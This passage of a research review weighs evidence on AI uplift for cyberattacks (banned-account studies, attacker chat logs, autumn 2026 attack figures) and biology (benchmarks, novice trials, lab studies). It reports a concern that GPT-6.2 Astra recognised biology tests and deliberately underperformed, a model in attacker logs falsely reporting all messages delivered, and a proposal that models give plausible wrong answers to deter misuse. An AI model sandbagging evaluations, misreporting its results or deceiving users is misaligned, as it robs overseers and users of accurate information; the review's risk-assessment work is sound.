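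Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a later campaign by a Russian espionage group against more than 20 organizations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The group used AI to monitor whether security products detected its malware, and to revise the malware when they did. Attackers can do much of this trial and error before any victim's defenders see the result. So a model that is mediocre at avoiding detection on its first try, as GPT-6 Astra was in Irregular's tests, might still be good enough for a patient group.

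### What 832 banned accounts used AI for

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They left out banned accounts that lacked enough detail to classify, and matched 13,873 observed activities to a standard catalog of what attackers do.

Most of these people used Claude to prepare for attacks. They used it to develop malicious software in 560 accounts (67%), but to move around inside a network they had already entered in only 54 (6.5%). AI may have been less useful at that later stage, but Anthropic may also have banned many people before they reached it, and others may have done the later work by hand or with another company's model.

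The researchers also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The share with a medium score or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The increase is too large to be chance, although Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of it. The types of activity also shifted. For example, use of AI to find accounts inside a compromised network rose by 8.9%, while its use for phishing fell by 8.6%.

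The risk score adds up the attacker's profile, the model's contribution, and the harm that did or could result. Someone who builds working malicious software but never uses it can therefore score highly, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean more victims. Guru and colleagues warn that the scores don't predict whether an attack will succeed. The increase in scores is evidence that people were getting more dangerous kinds of help, but it doesn't show how often that help led to a breach.

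Attackers' skill was only weakly related to the rest of their score, with a correlation of 0.28, where 1 is a perfect match. Davison (2026), in *What Anthropic learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats*, adds that the least-skilled attackers used about 16 different techniques on average and the most skilled about 20.

### What attackers' own logs contained

Anthropic can see what people ask its model to do, but often not what happens afterwards. Cisco Talos could see more of the results in its August 2026 analysis because it recovered attackers' instructions to AI models, along with some of their tools and stolen data. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) explains that the attackers had exposed these files online by mistake, so careless attackers are probably overrepresented in the sample. Talos calls the sample "a significant corpus" but doesn't say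 how many attackers it covers, so it can't be used to calculate an overall success rate.

The attackers used AI mainly to write malicious software, expand criminal operations and look for flaws in other people's systems. Some of those looking for flaws appeared to be honest researchers working for rewards. Safeguards stopped few of the attackers.

Several projects failed or only partly worked:

| What the attacker wanted | What happened |
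|---|---|
| Login details and files from a list of 9,180 systems | The attacker got data from 54 |
| A working password for a website | About 1.9 million guesses, none successful |
| Control of a public-facing server | The model seemed to make it crash but never gained control |
| A platform for sending bulk email | An authentication fault lasted throughout the recorded period, and one large provider limited the messages |

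In the first case, the attacker got data from 0.6% of the systems on the list. Many of the others may not have had the flaw, so this figure is a poor measure of the model's reliability. The model helped to write a program, which then did the searching. Once such a program works, its owner can run it against thousands more systems without using the model again. A test that counts how often a model can write the program would not capture most of this effect.

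In the password case, by contrast, a huge number of attempts achieved nothing, perhaps because the right password wasn't on the list or because something blocked the guesses.

The email platform shows how unreliable AI can be over a long project. Much of the work consisted of the model repairing problems that its own earlier changes had caused. It also produced implausible statistics, such as a report that all 2,050 messages sent had arrived. The attacker knew enough about bulk email to doubt this report, which a novice might have believed, and told the model to find the fault.

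Talos concluded that an attacker's existing skill largely determines what they can achieve with AI. Novices could build tools that technically worked but had trouble improving them. One person with little understanding of programming used AI to make a tool for flooding websites with traffic, and apparently already controlled nearly 2,000 internet-connected televisions to use with it. Skilled attackers built far more capable systems, including one that ran whole intrusions unattended and compromised a series of victims, mainly in Southeast Asia.

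This seems to contradict the study of banned accounts, where skill had only a weak connection with risk, because the two groups measured different things. Guru and colleagues scored the help that attackers sought and the harm it might do, while Talos looked at what attackers managed to build and how well it worked. A novice can ask for help with the most dangerous part of an attack, receive it, and still fail to use it.

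### The rise in autumn 2026

For most of 2026, the tests improved faster than the attack figures worsened. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing security fixes at record rates, but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. On November 3, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts still hadn't observed one.

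Three weeks later the UK's National Cyber Security Centre announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Both statements may be right. Investigators often need weeks to work out what happened in an attack, and AI-assisted attacks can become more common without the total rising if attackers are switching to new tools.

Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC found the tools made attacks faster, more persistent and cheaper, but exploited familiar weaknesses and gave attackers no abilities beyond those of a typical attacker. The NCSC still calls this an uplift in capability, and by the formula above it is one, because each attacker can try more targets. The finding also matches the NCSC's expectation in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI would make attackers faster and more efficient without changing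 their goals.

The NCSC also found that defenders could easily detect the attacks, though it warned that future tools might be stealthier. Standard security practice could have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

Figures from Japan suggest a much sharper increase. According to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026), the country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring. That is about 52 a day, up from fewer than seven. The article reports that AI is suspected in many of the breaches but doesn't give a count.

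A sevenfold increase in reports is hard to dismiss, but the number of attacks may have grown by less. One of the criminal groups in Anthropic's 2026 report broke into a software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. If each customer filed a report, that one intrusion would produce about 200 reports. The Japanese total would be much better evidence about AI if it came with the number of separate intrusions and the share in which investigators found signs of AI use.

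On December 5, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, as Newsweek reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026). The NCSC's warning is consistent with this timing. Neither agency has published a figure for how many of these attacks would have failed or not happened without AI.

It is hard to judge how much AI added even to a single attack, such as the largest theft of the autumn. In late October, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026) reports that the FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. Futurism reported in November that Binance's investigation described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool.

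The security executive Ori Segal disputes that the Binance theft was an AI attack in the usual sense. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), Segal points out that the AI tool belonged to Binance and argues that none of the other steps needed AI. That is a good reason not to treat the theft as evidence of what models can do for attackers. But the tool may still have been essential, because a theft can depend on a single step. How much it mattered depends on whether the thieves would have found another way in, even after months of preparation.

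### The sceptical case

Most attackers may not need the abilities that the hardest tests measure. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, argues that criminals want easy money, not a technical challenge, and that they still find plenty of victims using flaws that are several years old. As of September, Sanabria had seen no increase in attacks using previously unknown flaws, and little evidence that criminals were routinely using AI to find them. Martin noted that even the AI models that reached real systems during security tests that summer mostly got in by basic means.

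Sanabria was probably right about novelty, since the NCSC reported two months later that the attacks it was seeing used familiar weaknesses. But AI can still add many victims if it gives criminals time to attack more of the systems with those weaknesses. Sanabria also expected criminals to adopt AI quickly once it could do the whole job, so the quiet period before September is weak evidence about what would follow.

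Sanabria also argues that the tests under discussion didn't report costs, and that even a five-figure sum might put attackers off. That was a reasonable doubt, but GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on AISI's hardest range was $168. Some attackers use stolen AI accounts, so their expected monetary cost per success is close to zero, although they still risk losing access. Talos found signs that several were using accounts stolen from companies, and Anthropic describes a stolen account key that criminals used for about three weeks to attack other organizations.

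A stronger reason for doubt is that a breach doesn't make money by itself. The bottleneck may be selling the stolen data, extorting the victim or laundering the proceeds. Lukošiūtė and Swanda similarly argue that writing the message is a small part of a phishing operation, which also needs infrastructure and expertise. They cite Cormac Herley's argument that some scammers deliberately write unconvincing emails so that only the most gullible people reply. Such scammers have little use for a model that writes more convincingly.

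AI help with the earlier steps of an attack can still increase harm when the last step is the bottleneck. Suppose a gang has enough people to extort ten victims a month. If AI raises its number of breaches from ten to 100, the gang can still extort only ten victims, but it can choose the ten most able to pay. The other 90 organizations have also lost control of their data, which the gang may sell. Spies, and political attackers who only want to cause damage, don't need to collect payment, so this bottleneck doesn't limit them.

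AI can help with the later steps too. In the Talos case with 54 successes, the attacker had already built tools for exploiting the stolen access, including one that checked cryptocurrency balances. Much of the work in extortion is reading large amounts of stolen data to find what would hurt the victim most, and models are good at that.

### Ability without skill

In July 2026, two months before Sanabria's post, the security technologist Bruce Schneier argued in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, published on Schneier on Security, that AI is separating ability from skill. In 1998, members of a hacker group told the US Senate that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. Whether or not that was true, only people with their expertise could have tried. Ready-made hacking tools later let people without it carry out simpler attacks, and Schneier thinks AI is now extending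 this to whole intrusions. If so, it is only partly reassuring that existing criminals have easy ways to attack, because many of the new attackers would be people who previously had none.

Schneier also thinks these newcomers will be less restrained. Doctors know how to poison people but rarely do, partly because their long training also teaches them professional ethics. This argument is less convincing for hacking, because many skilled hackers learned outside any profession and some became criminals.

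Some evidence suggests that unskilled people can already succeed. Fadilpašić (2026), in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*, reports that a novice breached 14 companies with AI agents doing most of the work, but left serious gaps in the operation. Anthropic goes further, listing as a 2026 trend that sophisticated attacks no longer require skilled attackers. Its examples include a political activist who attacked several victims using stolen AI accounts. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so we can't tell from them how many other novices tried and failed, but judging by the Talos logs, many probably did.

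Schneier's argument can hold even if novices fail at a high rate. Suppose 1,000 skilled attackers each try ten targets and succeed against 10% of them, for a total of 1,000 victims. If AI brings in 20,000 novices who each try ten targets and succeed against 1%, they add 2,000 victims. The average success rate across all attackers would fall from 10% to about 1.4%, but the number of victims would triple.

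These numbers are invented, and the real increase would be smaller if the novices kept finding the same vulnerable organizations. Most of the extra victims would probably be organizations that had neglected basic security.

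## Biology tests on a computer

Researchers who study AI in cyberattacks can compare test scores with real attacks. Biology has very few real cases, so estimates of the danger depend much more on tests. Most of these tests require only written answers.

### What the questions measure

Written biology tests cover three main abilities: knowing facts, troubleshooting (working out why an experiment went wrong), and planning a piece of work. The best-known troubleshooting test is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). SecureBio, the biosecurity organization that runs it, describes it as 322 questions on the practical knowledge needed in a virology laboratory. Some include images. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes that the VCT leaves out explicitly hazardous material. The test therefore measures knowledge relevant to misuse, not the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish.

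Each question lists between four and ten statements, and Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that an answer counts only if it picks out all the correct ones. If mistakes on different statements are independent, someone who judges each of five statements correctly 74% of the time would get the whole question right about 22% of the time, which is roughly what experts score. At 91% per statement, the score would be about 62%. So a model that scores almost three times as high as the experts may be only about 1.2 times as accurate on single statements. The strict scoring is still useful because in much laboratory work one wrong detail can spoil the result.

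Expert virologists scored 22% on a test of hard questions, with 15 to 30 minutes for each one. They could use any resource except AI and their colleagues. In a real laboratory they could also ask a colleague or repeat the experiment, so 22% is not their success rate at work. For the same reason, a model's score is not its chance of solving a real problem.

In a written question, the author has also already decided which facts to include, but a novice with a failed experiment has to notice what matters and describe it to the model. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* similarly says that tests using charts and images from scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of ordinary laboratory data. To address this, OpenAI introduced 100 tasks in November 2026 based on raw experimental data.

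Scores from different companies can be hard to compare. The Beam report counts 279 questions in the VCT, not 322, and uses only the 107 that don't need images. Companies also leave out a lot of detail. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked companies' reports against 23 criteria for what readers need to know about a test. For one test of laboratory procedures, OpenAI's report on its o3 model at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied.

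### Scores since 2025

In 2025, o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on VCT questions in their own specialties. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (December 2026) gives the newer GPT-6.2 Astra a VCT score of about 61%, compared with 21.6% for experts.

The model scored about the same on a newer version of the VCT that SecureBio designed to be harder to solve by shortcuts. That makes it less likely that the model is just exploiting clues in how the questions are written.

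GPT-6.2 Astra's VCT score is only about three percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra's. The newer model also did slightly better on a test about human pathogens, but worse on one about molecular biology and another about very specialized knowledge. SecureBio concluded that the model remained highly capable but was not a clear advance. By contrast, SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found the previous summer that GPT-5.6 Sol outscored every earlier model on three of four knowledge tests.

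SecureBio's scores leave out questions that a model refused to answer, so they measure the model's ability, not the help an ordinary user would get.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sets of biology tests for its "High" and "Critical" capability levels. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the model did slightly worse than before on the High tests and slightly better on the Critical ones. OpenAI rated the model High. Mowshowitz worries that it may have recognized the tests and deliberately underperformed. The card reports more signs of such recognition than for GPT-6 Astra, so similar scores are now weaker evidence that the model's ability hasn't changed.

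OpenAI also asked two experts in pandemic science to test whether the model could come up with new biological threats. The experts used short, open-ended prompts, like those of someone without specialist knowledge. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes a passage reporting that they found the model struggled to combine known ideas in creative ways. This is reassuring about the model's ability to invent new threats, but it is weaker evidence of how much the model could help someone use existing knowledge, or of what an expert could get from it with more detailed prompts.

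### A trial with 57 novices

None of these scores measures what a person could do with the model's help. Zhang and colleagues, most of them from SecureBio and the data company Scale AI, studied this with 57 novices and eight sets of tasks. Some novices could use several leading models of 2025, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the others could use the internet but no AI.

Ten of the novices, most with backgrounds such as English, film or psychology, answered the written questions over two months, alternating between working with AI and without it. The other 47 had technical training and could program. They did the coding tasks and a virology task, and each typically completed one task, either with AI or without it. Time limits ranged from an hour and a half for many of the written questions to 13 hours for the virology task.

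Across all the tasks, AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, a factor of about three and a half. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87.

| Task set | Novices, internet only | Novices with AI | Experts, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
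| One of the coding tasks | 16.7% | 77.8% | Not compared |
| Long virology task | 58.2% | 53.4% | Not compared |

The novices with AI did better than those without it on seven of the eight sets, and better than the experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. On the fourth, a molecular biology test, experts scored 32.5% and novices with AI scored 25.3%.

AI made no significant difference on the long virology task, which was the closest of the eight to planning a whole project. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because they gave every participant the main scientific paper on the subject, so nobody needed AI to find it. That may be right, but only about 15 people did this task, so the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The researchers also accidentally left a required section out of the instructions.

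On many tests, the models did better alone than with a novice. On the molecular biology test, models alone scored 49.2%, almost twice the score of novices who used them. Many participants would have done better by copying a model's answers. The clearest exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test that covers many subjects, where novices with AI scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. But a few participants found questions from this test online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on it early, so this result may be unreliable.

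### What it means to beat the experts

The trial is good evidence that AI models from 2025 helped novices answer hard biology questions. The effect was large, and it appeared on most of the task sets even though the control group could use the internet.

The comparison with experts is weaker. Novices had up to 90 minutes per VCT question, while experts had at most 30. Experts also worked without AI, so the result doesn't show how a novice with a model compares with an expert using the same model. If AI helps both, the expert may still be well ahead.

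It is also hard to say how much AI would help other people. Only ten participants answered the written questions, and for most tests just two people attempted each question. Some participants had experience testing language models, which might have made them better at using AI than most novices. Today's models are much stronger, but users might still fail to get the most out of them.

Even with AI, the novices answered most VCT questions incorrectly. They outscored the experts, but experts also do badly on this test, and beating them on it is far from being able to do a virologist's job. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) compares this trial with the laboratory trial mentioned earlier, in which AI had no significant effect, and concludes that AI is lowering knowledge barriers faster than physical ones.

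Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of the trial's AI users gave no sign of difficulty in getting past the models' safeguards. This figure is based on what participants wrote about their work, so it would include anyone who never met a refusal. The VCT leaves out explicitly hazardous material, so many of its questions may not have triggered any safeguards. The figure is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if the same people asked for something clearly dangerous.

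### Errors that sink a plan

A quiz gives credit for each question separately, but a single mistake can ruin a plan. In some trials, people therefore write a complete plan, with or without AI, and graders count its critical failures, which are errors that would each make the whole plan fail.

Counting critical failures can give a very different result from averaging scores. If graders mark two plans out of 50, a plan that would work might lose five points for vague explanations and score 90%. The other plan might score 98%, losing only one point, for an error that makes it useless. The average score then ranks the useless plan higher. Counting critical failures ranks the plans correctly, because only the second plan has one.

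This is why the count reflects reliability better than average accuracy does. In an average, good work on the easy steps can offset a fatal error elsewhere.

Anthropic used this method in a virology trial. *Section 2*, an online summary of the risk evaluations in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that people using the model averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for people using Claude Opus 4.6. Average scores ranged from 27% for the control group to 68% for Mythos Preview working as an agent.

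The newer model cut critical failures by about a third, but people using it still made more than four such errors on average, and one is enough to make a plan fail. Someone who saw only the average scores might wrongly think the best plans were two-thirds of the way to working.

The average number of critical failures doesn't show how many plans had none. If failures were scattered at random, a group averaging six per plan would produce a plan without any about once in 400 attempts. With an average of four, it would be about once in 55, and with an average of one, more than once in three. A steady fall in the average could therefore lead to a sudden rise in the number of workable plans. But failures probably aren't random. If everyone gets the same step wrong, no plan will work, even if the average is low. The share of plans with no critical failures would be more informative than the average.

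Critical failures also differ in how much they harm a plan. An experienced person might notice and fix one on the first day, while another might stay hidden until the end of the work, but each counts as one failure. A plan with two obvious errors therefore has a worse count than a plan with one subtle error, but may be more useful to an expert.

Anthropic's November 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 describes a harder exercise, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results. Teams that included specialists had 16 hours to work with the model on a research scenario, such as one about viruses that infect bacteria or one about rare-earth metals. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But no report so far has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

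These two results measure different kinds of uplift. The model saved people a great deal of reading and analysis, and most participants thought they couldn't have finished in time without it. It did much less to make the plans workable. Anthropic found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as citing papers that were only loosely relevant. It also found the model poor at judging how new an idea was and which technical details mattered. The scenarios called for original research, so the low feasibility scores don't show that the model would be equally unreliable on familiar work.

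### When the user can't check the answer

Errors like these harm a novice's work more than an expert's. An expert may notice that a confident but wrong answer conflicts with something they know, and lose only a few minutes. A novice may base the next month's work on it and, when that work fails, not know which of the many earlier answers to doubt.

This difference grows with the length of a plan. If a plan has five serious errors, an expert who catches each one 80% of the time would catch all five about 33% of the time. A novice who catches each one 20% of the time would catch all five about once in 3,000 plans. The same draft could save an expert a week and be worthless to a novice, so a model that makes mistakes may give more uplift to people with some training than to people with none.

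Zhang and colleagues found direct evidence that novices can't judge their own answers well. When AI users said they were 100% confident, they were right only about 45% of the time, even though 83% of the AI users tried to verify what the models told them. People without AI were right about 35% of the time at the same level of confidence, so AI improved novices' judgment somewhat.

For the same reason, pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, is a poor guide to what a novice could achieve in written biology. If only one answer in ten is good, researchers can find it because they have the answer key, and an expert may recognize it. A novice choosing at random would pick it 10% of the time, which is no better than asking the model once.

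Novices can ask a model the same question several times and choose the most common answer. This helps only if the model is usually right about that question. If a model gives the right answer 60% of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise, the majority of five attempts is right about 68% of the time. If it is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 32% of the time. Asking different models may help more, unless they learned the same mistake from similar sources. In the trial, about half of the AI users expressed uncertainty when they compared answers from different models.

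The novice's weakness may matter less as models improve. Participants in the trial who deferred more to the models tended to do better, and copying the answers of a model that is right 61% of the time would score higher than both the novices and the experts did on the VCT. But copying works best for separate questions. In a long plan, the novice still doesn't know which copied answers are wrong.

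Zhang and colleagues suggest using this weakness as a safeguard. They argue that a plausible but wrong answer can deter misuse better than a refusal, because a refusal prompts people to look elsewhere while a wrong answer wastes their time. But a model can't always distinguish a malicious novice from a biology student, who would be just as unable to spot the error.

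## Laboratory trials with novices

A written plan can't show whether its author could carry it out by hand, so researchers have to test people in a laboratory. The largest such trial lasted eight weeks in the summer of 2025 and cost $1.9 million, according to METR, one of whose researchers helped to lead it. AI made no significant difference to the trial's main result, which is the best evidence that written tests exaggerate the danger in biology. But very few participants finished the tasks, and later work has changed the explanation of why the others failed.

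### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial for which the research nonprofit Active Site recruited 153 people. After everyone had four hours of training in using language models, the researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could use any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous requests switched off.

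The five tasks were standard laboratory work that together modelled a longer workflow. Participants started with a warm-up, followed by three core tasks and a measurement task. The researchers set a goal for each task but gave no instructions, so participants had to find a method, work out how to use the equipment and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They had 39 four-hour sessions and could attempt each task as often as they liked. The scientists who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

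"Novice" here meant someone with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Most participants were undergraduates, and half were studying a biological subject, so they knew more biology than a typical member of the public.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. If AI made no difference, chance alone would produce a result at least this good for the AI group about 76% of the time (P = 0.759).

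These percentages give the share of participants who succeeded at least once in eight weeks of unlimited attempts, so they are closer to pass@k than to a success rate per attempt. Participants could already discard their failures, and about 94% still finished without a complete set of successes.

### What nine completions can rule out

There were so few completions that two more in the AI group would have put it ahead of the internet group, at 7.8% to 6.6%. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the internet group's true rate was 6.6%, the AI group's could be from about 1.6% to 17%.

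Hong and colleagues had expected many more people to finish. They planned the trial for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, a difference of 21.6 percentage points and a ratio of about 2.1. The results make a gain of more than 20 points very unlikely, but a ratio of 2.1 is well within the confidence interval. AI may therefore have doubled a novice's low chance of finishing.

The researchers calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of finishing, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial like this would have found a significant effect only 36% of the time. So the null result doesn't prove that there was no uplift. Under Vaccaro and colleagues' standard, a claim of safety requires any effect to fall within limits set in advance. This trial would meet that standard if the limit were a tripling of the success rate, but not if it were a doubling.

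The result still surprised most people who had tried to predict it. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters, including biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions. The median forecast was 12% without AI and 27% with it. The virologists, who knew the work best, were furthest off, at 30% and 40%.

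After seeing the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused disease outbreak in 2028. Nine raised it and 30 left it unchanged. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small revision seems right, because the trial was better evidence about how hard the tasks were for novices than about how much AI helped.

### Where the AI group did better

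On single tasks, many more people succeeded, so the comparison is more informative. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives these success rates:

| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Warm-up: measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| First core task: cell culture | 69% | 55% |
| Second core task | 16% | 18% |
| Third core task | 18% | 12% |
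| Measurement task | 10% | 7% |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The difference in cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing) came closest to significance (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the difference on this task was significant, with 80% of the AI group succeeding compared with 63% of the other group. The AI group also finished it about six days sooner and needed fewer attempts.

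The cell culture result is some evidence that AI helps in the laboratory, but it is not conclusive, because Hong and colleagues tested the last four tasks separately without adjusting for the number of tests. If AI had no effect on any of the four and the tests were independent, at least one would look significant about 19% of the time.

The researchers also split those four tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because someone who does well early counts as a success at every later step they reach, so the same early advantage can be counted many times.

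The researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). They put the chance that AI helped at all at about 86%. AI helped novices considerably more in the computer-based trial by Zhang and colleagues, although the tasks and participants were different.

For the three core tasks together, the statistical model estimated that AI multiplied the completion rate by 1.32, even though the AI group had completed them slightly less often. The estimate is higher than the raw result because the statistical model also uses results from the other tasks. That is reasonable if AI helps with different tasks in similar ways, but the participants' conversations with the AI models suggest that it didn't. The AI models gave good step-by-step instructions for cell culture but often gave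 wrong answers on the second core task. The researchers also chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished. It seems more likely that AI helped modestly than that it didn't help at all, but the trial doesn't establish this.

Participants may also have used the models badly. Four in ten of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have made it easier to get a useful diagnosis of what had gone wrong. But people who used the models more heavily or uploaded more images were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, the AI group came to find AI less helpful, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them.

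### The reanalysis of the second core task

The second core task began with a problem that participants could solve on a computer, which was to choose the right materials from a list and then a suitable method. In the original analysis, 56 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials requested the right ones, but only 12 went on to succeed. It looked as though nearly everyone knew what to do but most lacked the skill to do it.

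*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reports a reanalysis by SecureBio and RAND that changes this explanation. The reanalysis used participants' notebooks to check what each person had used in their last attempt. Many of the 56 had requested several materials, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones.

| Stage of the second core task | People in the AI group |
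|---|---|
| Started the trial | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right materials | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Of the 65 people who failed, 17 never requested materials, 31 had a plan that could not work, and 17 had a sound plan but failed to carry it out in the lab. By the original count, 21% of those with the right materials succeeded. Of the 29 people with a sound plan, 41% succeeded. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the low uplift may partly reflect the models' mistakes as well as a lack of hands-on skill.

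That seems right, but the 41% doesn't show how the other 31 would have done with better advice. The people who found a sound plan, sometimes despite wrong answers from a model, may also have been more careful or more able at the bench. The trial's main results suggest that ability did vary a lot. If success at each core task had been independent, about 2% of the AI group and 1% of the internet group would have completed all three. The actual rates were several times higher, because the same people tended to succeed repeatedly. (Participants also had to succeed at the first core task before attempting the third.)

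The value of correct advice depends on the size of this difference in ability. If the 31 people with unsound plans had received sound ones and done as well as the other 29, about 13 more would have succeeded, and the group's success rate on this task would have risen from 16% to 32%. If they had been half as likely to succeed as the other 29, the rate would have reached 24%. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that those people might have failed at the bench even with sound plans, and say only that the success rate there "could be as high as 41%".

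The 41% could also underestimate what novices can do with a sound plan from the start, because the 29 include anyone who found the right plan in the final week and had little time left to practice. Only a trial that gave a correct plan to a random half of the participants could separate the effect of the advice from the ability of the people who followed it.

It is also unclear how much the models' mistakes held the AI group back compared with the internet group. Hong and colleagues found that the AI group requested materials sooner, but the two groups requested the correct ones at similar rates. The internet group may have made just as many mistakes without AI.

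The most important finding for today's risk is that models from 2026 no longer make several of the consequential mistakes that models made in the trial. They also cope better with badly written questions, which novices are likely to ask. A new trial that gave novices these models might find more uplift. But the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues expected only a small change, predicting that 7% of an AI group would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat.

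A model that can correct known mistakes still isn't necessarily a good guide when an experiment goes wrong. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records from 20 points at which a real laboratory had decided what to do next. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each met about 41% of the criteria for a good decision. The criteria came from the laboratory's own decisions, so a different but sensible choice could lose marks. One-sentence hints showed that the models often had the knowledge but had failed to apply it. Novices, unlike experts, probably couldn't supply such hints.

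### The Los Alamos pilot and other trials

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a much smaller study that Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States ran with ten of its employees, none of whom had laboratory experience. Five had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet, and the other five had only the internet. The laboratory says OpenAI provided the models. Participants had two attempts at a routine three-day procedure with harmless bacteria.

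| Result | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the procedure on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Completed it within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| A laboratory test confirmed the product | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The AI group did better on every measure, but the study is too small for this to be strong evidence. Even if AI made no difference, a gap at least as large as the one on the first attempt would favor the AI group about 26% of the time. The gap also shrank after the second attempt, though only three people account for the change. It may have shrunk because AI saves people from early mistakes they would otherwise correct on the next try, in which case AI would matter less to someone with plenty of time.

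Experts also helped participants who got stuck. This may have hidden some of AI's benefit, because people without AI could get help from an expert instead. It also means the results don't show what a novice could do alone.

The researchers' observations may be more useful than the counts. In early sessions, the researchers tried a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak. Its instructions included pressing a red button on equipment that had none, and volunteers found the interface distracting. The o1 model seemed to avoid this mistake, but participants said its long answers slowed them down. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that such studies should focus on describing how people use AI, because participants and laboratories vary too much for a simple test of significance. That approach is a good way to find out why AI helps or fails, but developers can't use it to measure how large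 the effect is.

A literature survey in mid-2026 counted 11 trials of how much AI helps people with biology tasks. Only the Active Site trial and the Los Alamos pilot took place in a laboratory, and both tested novices. The survey wasn't exhaustive. Hong and colleagues mention laboratory work by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, but they say all the earlier studies were tiny pilots, short, or both. Nearly everything known about uplift in the laboratory therefore comes from one trial of models that are now more than a year old.

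### How much of a barrier is tacit knowledge?

One interpretation of the Active Site result was that AI can't supply the tacit knowledge laboratory work depends on. *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a commentary on the Los Alamos pilot, similarly objects that most discussion treats uplift as a benchmark score and misses what matters in a laboratory. If hands-on skill is the main obstacle, a model could answer every written question correctly and still be of little use to a novice.

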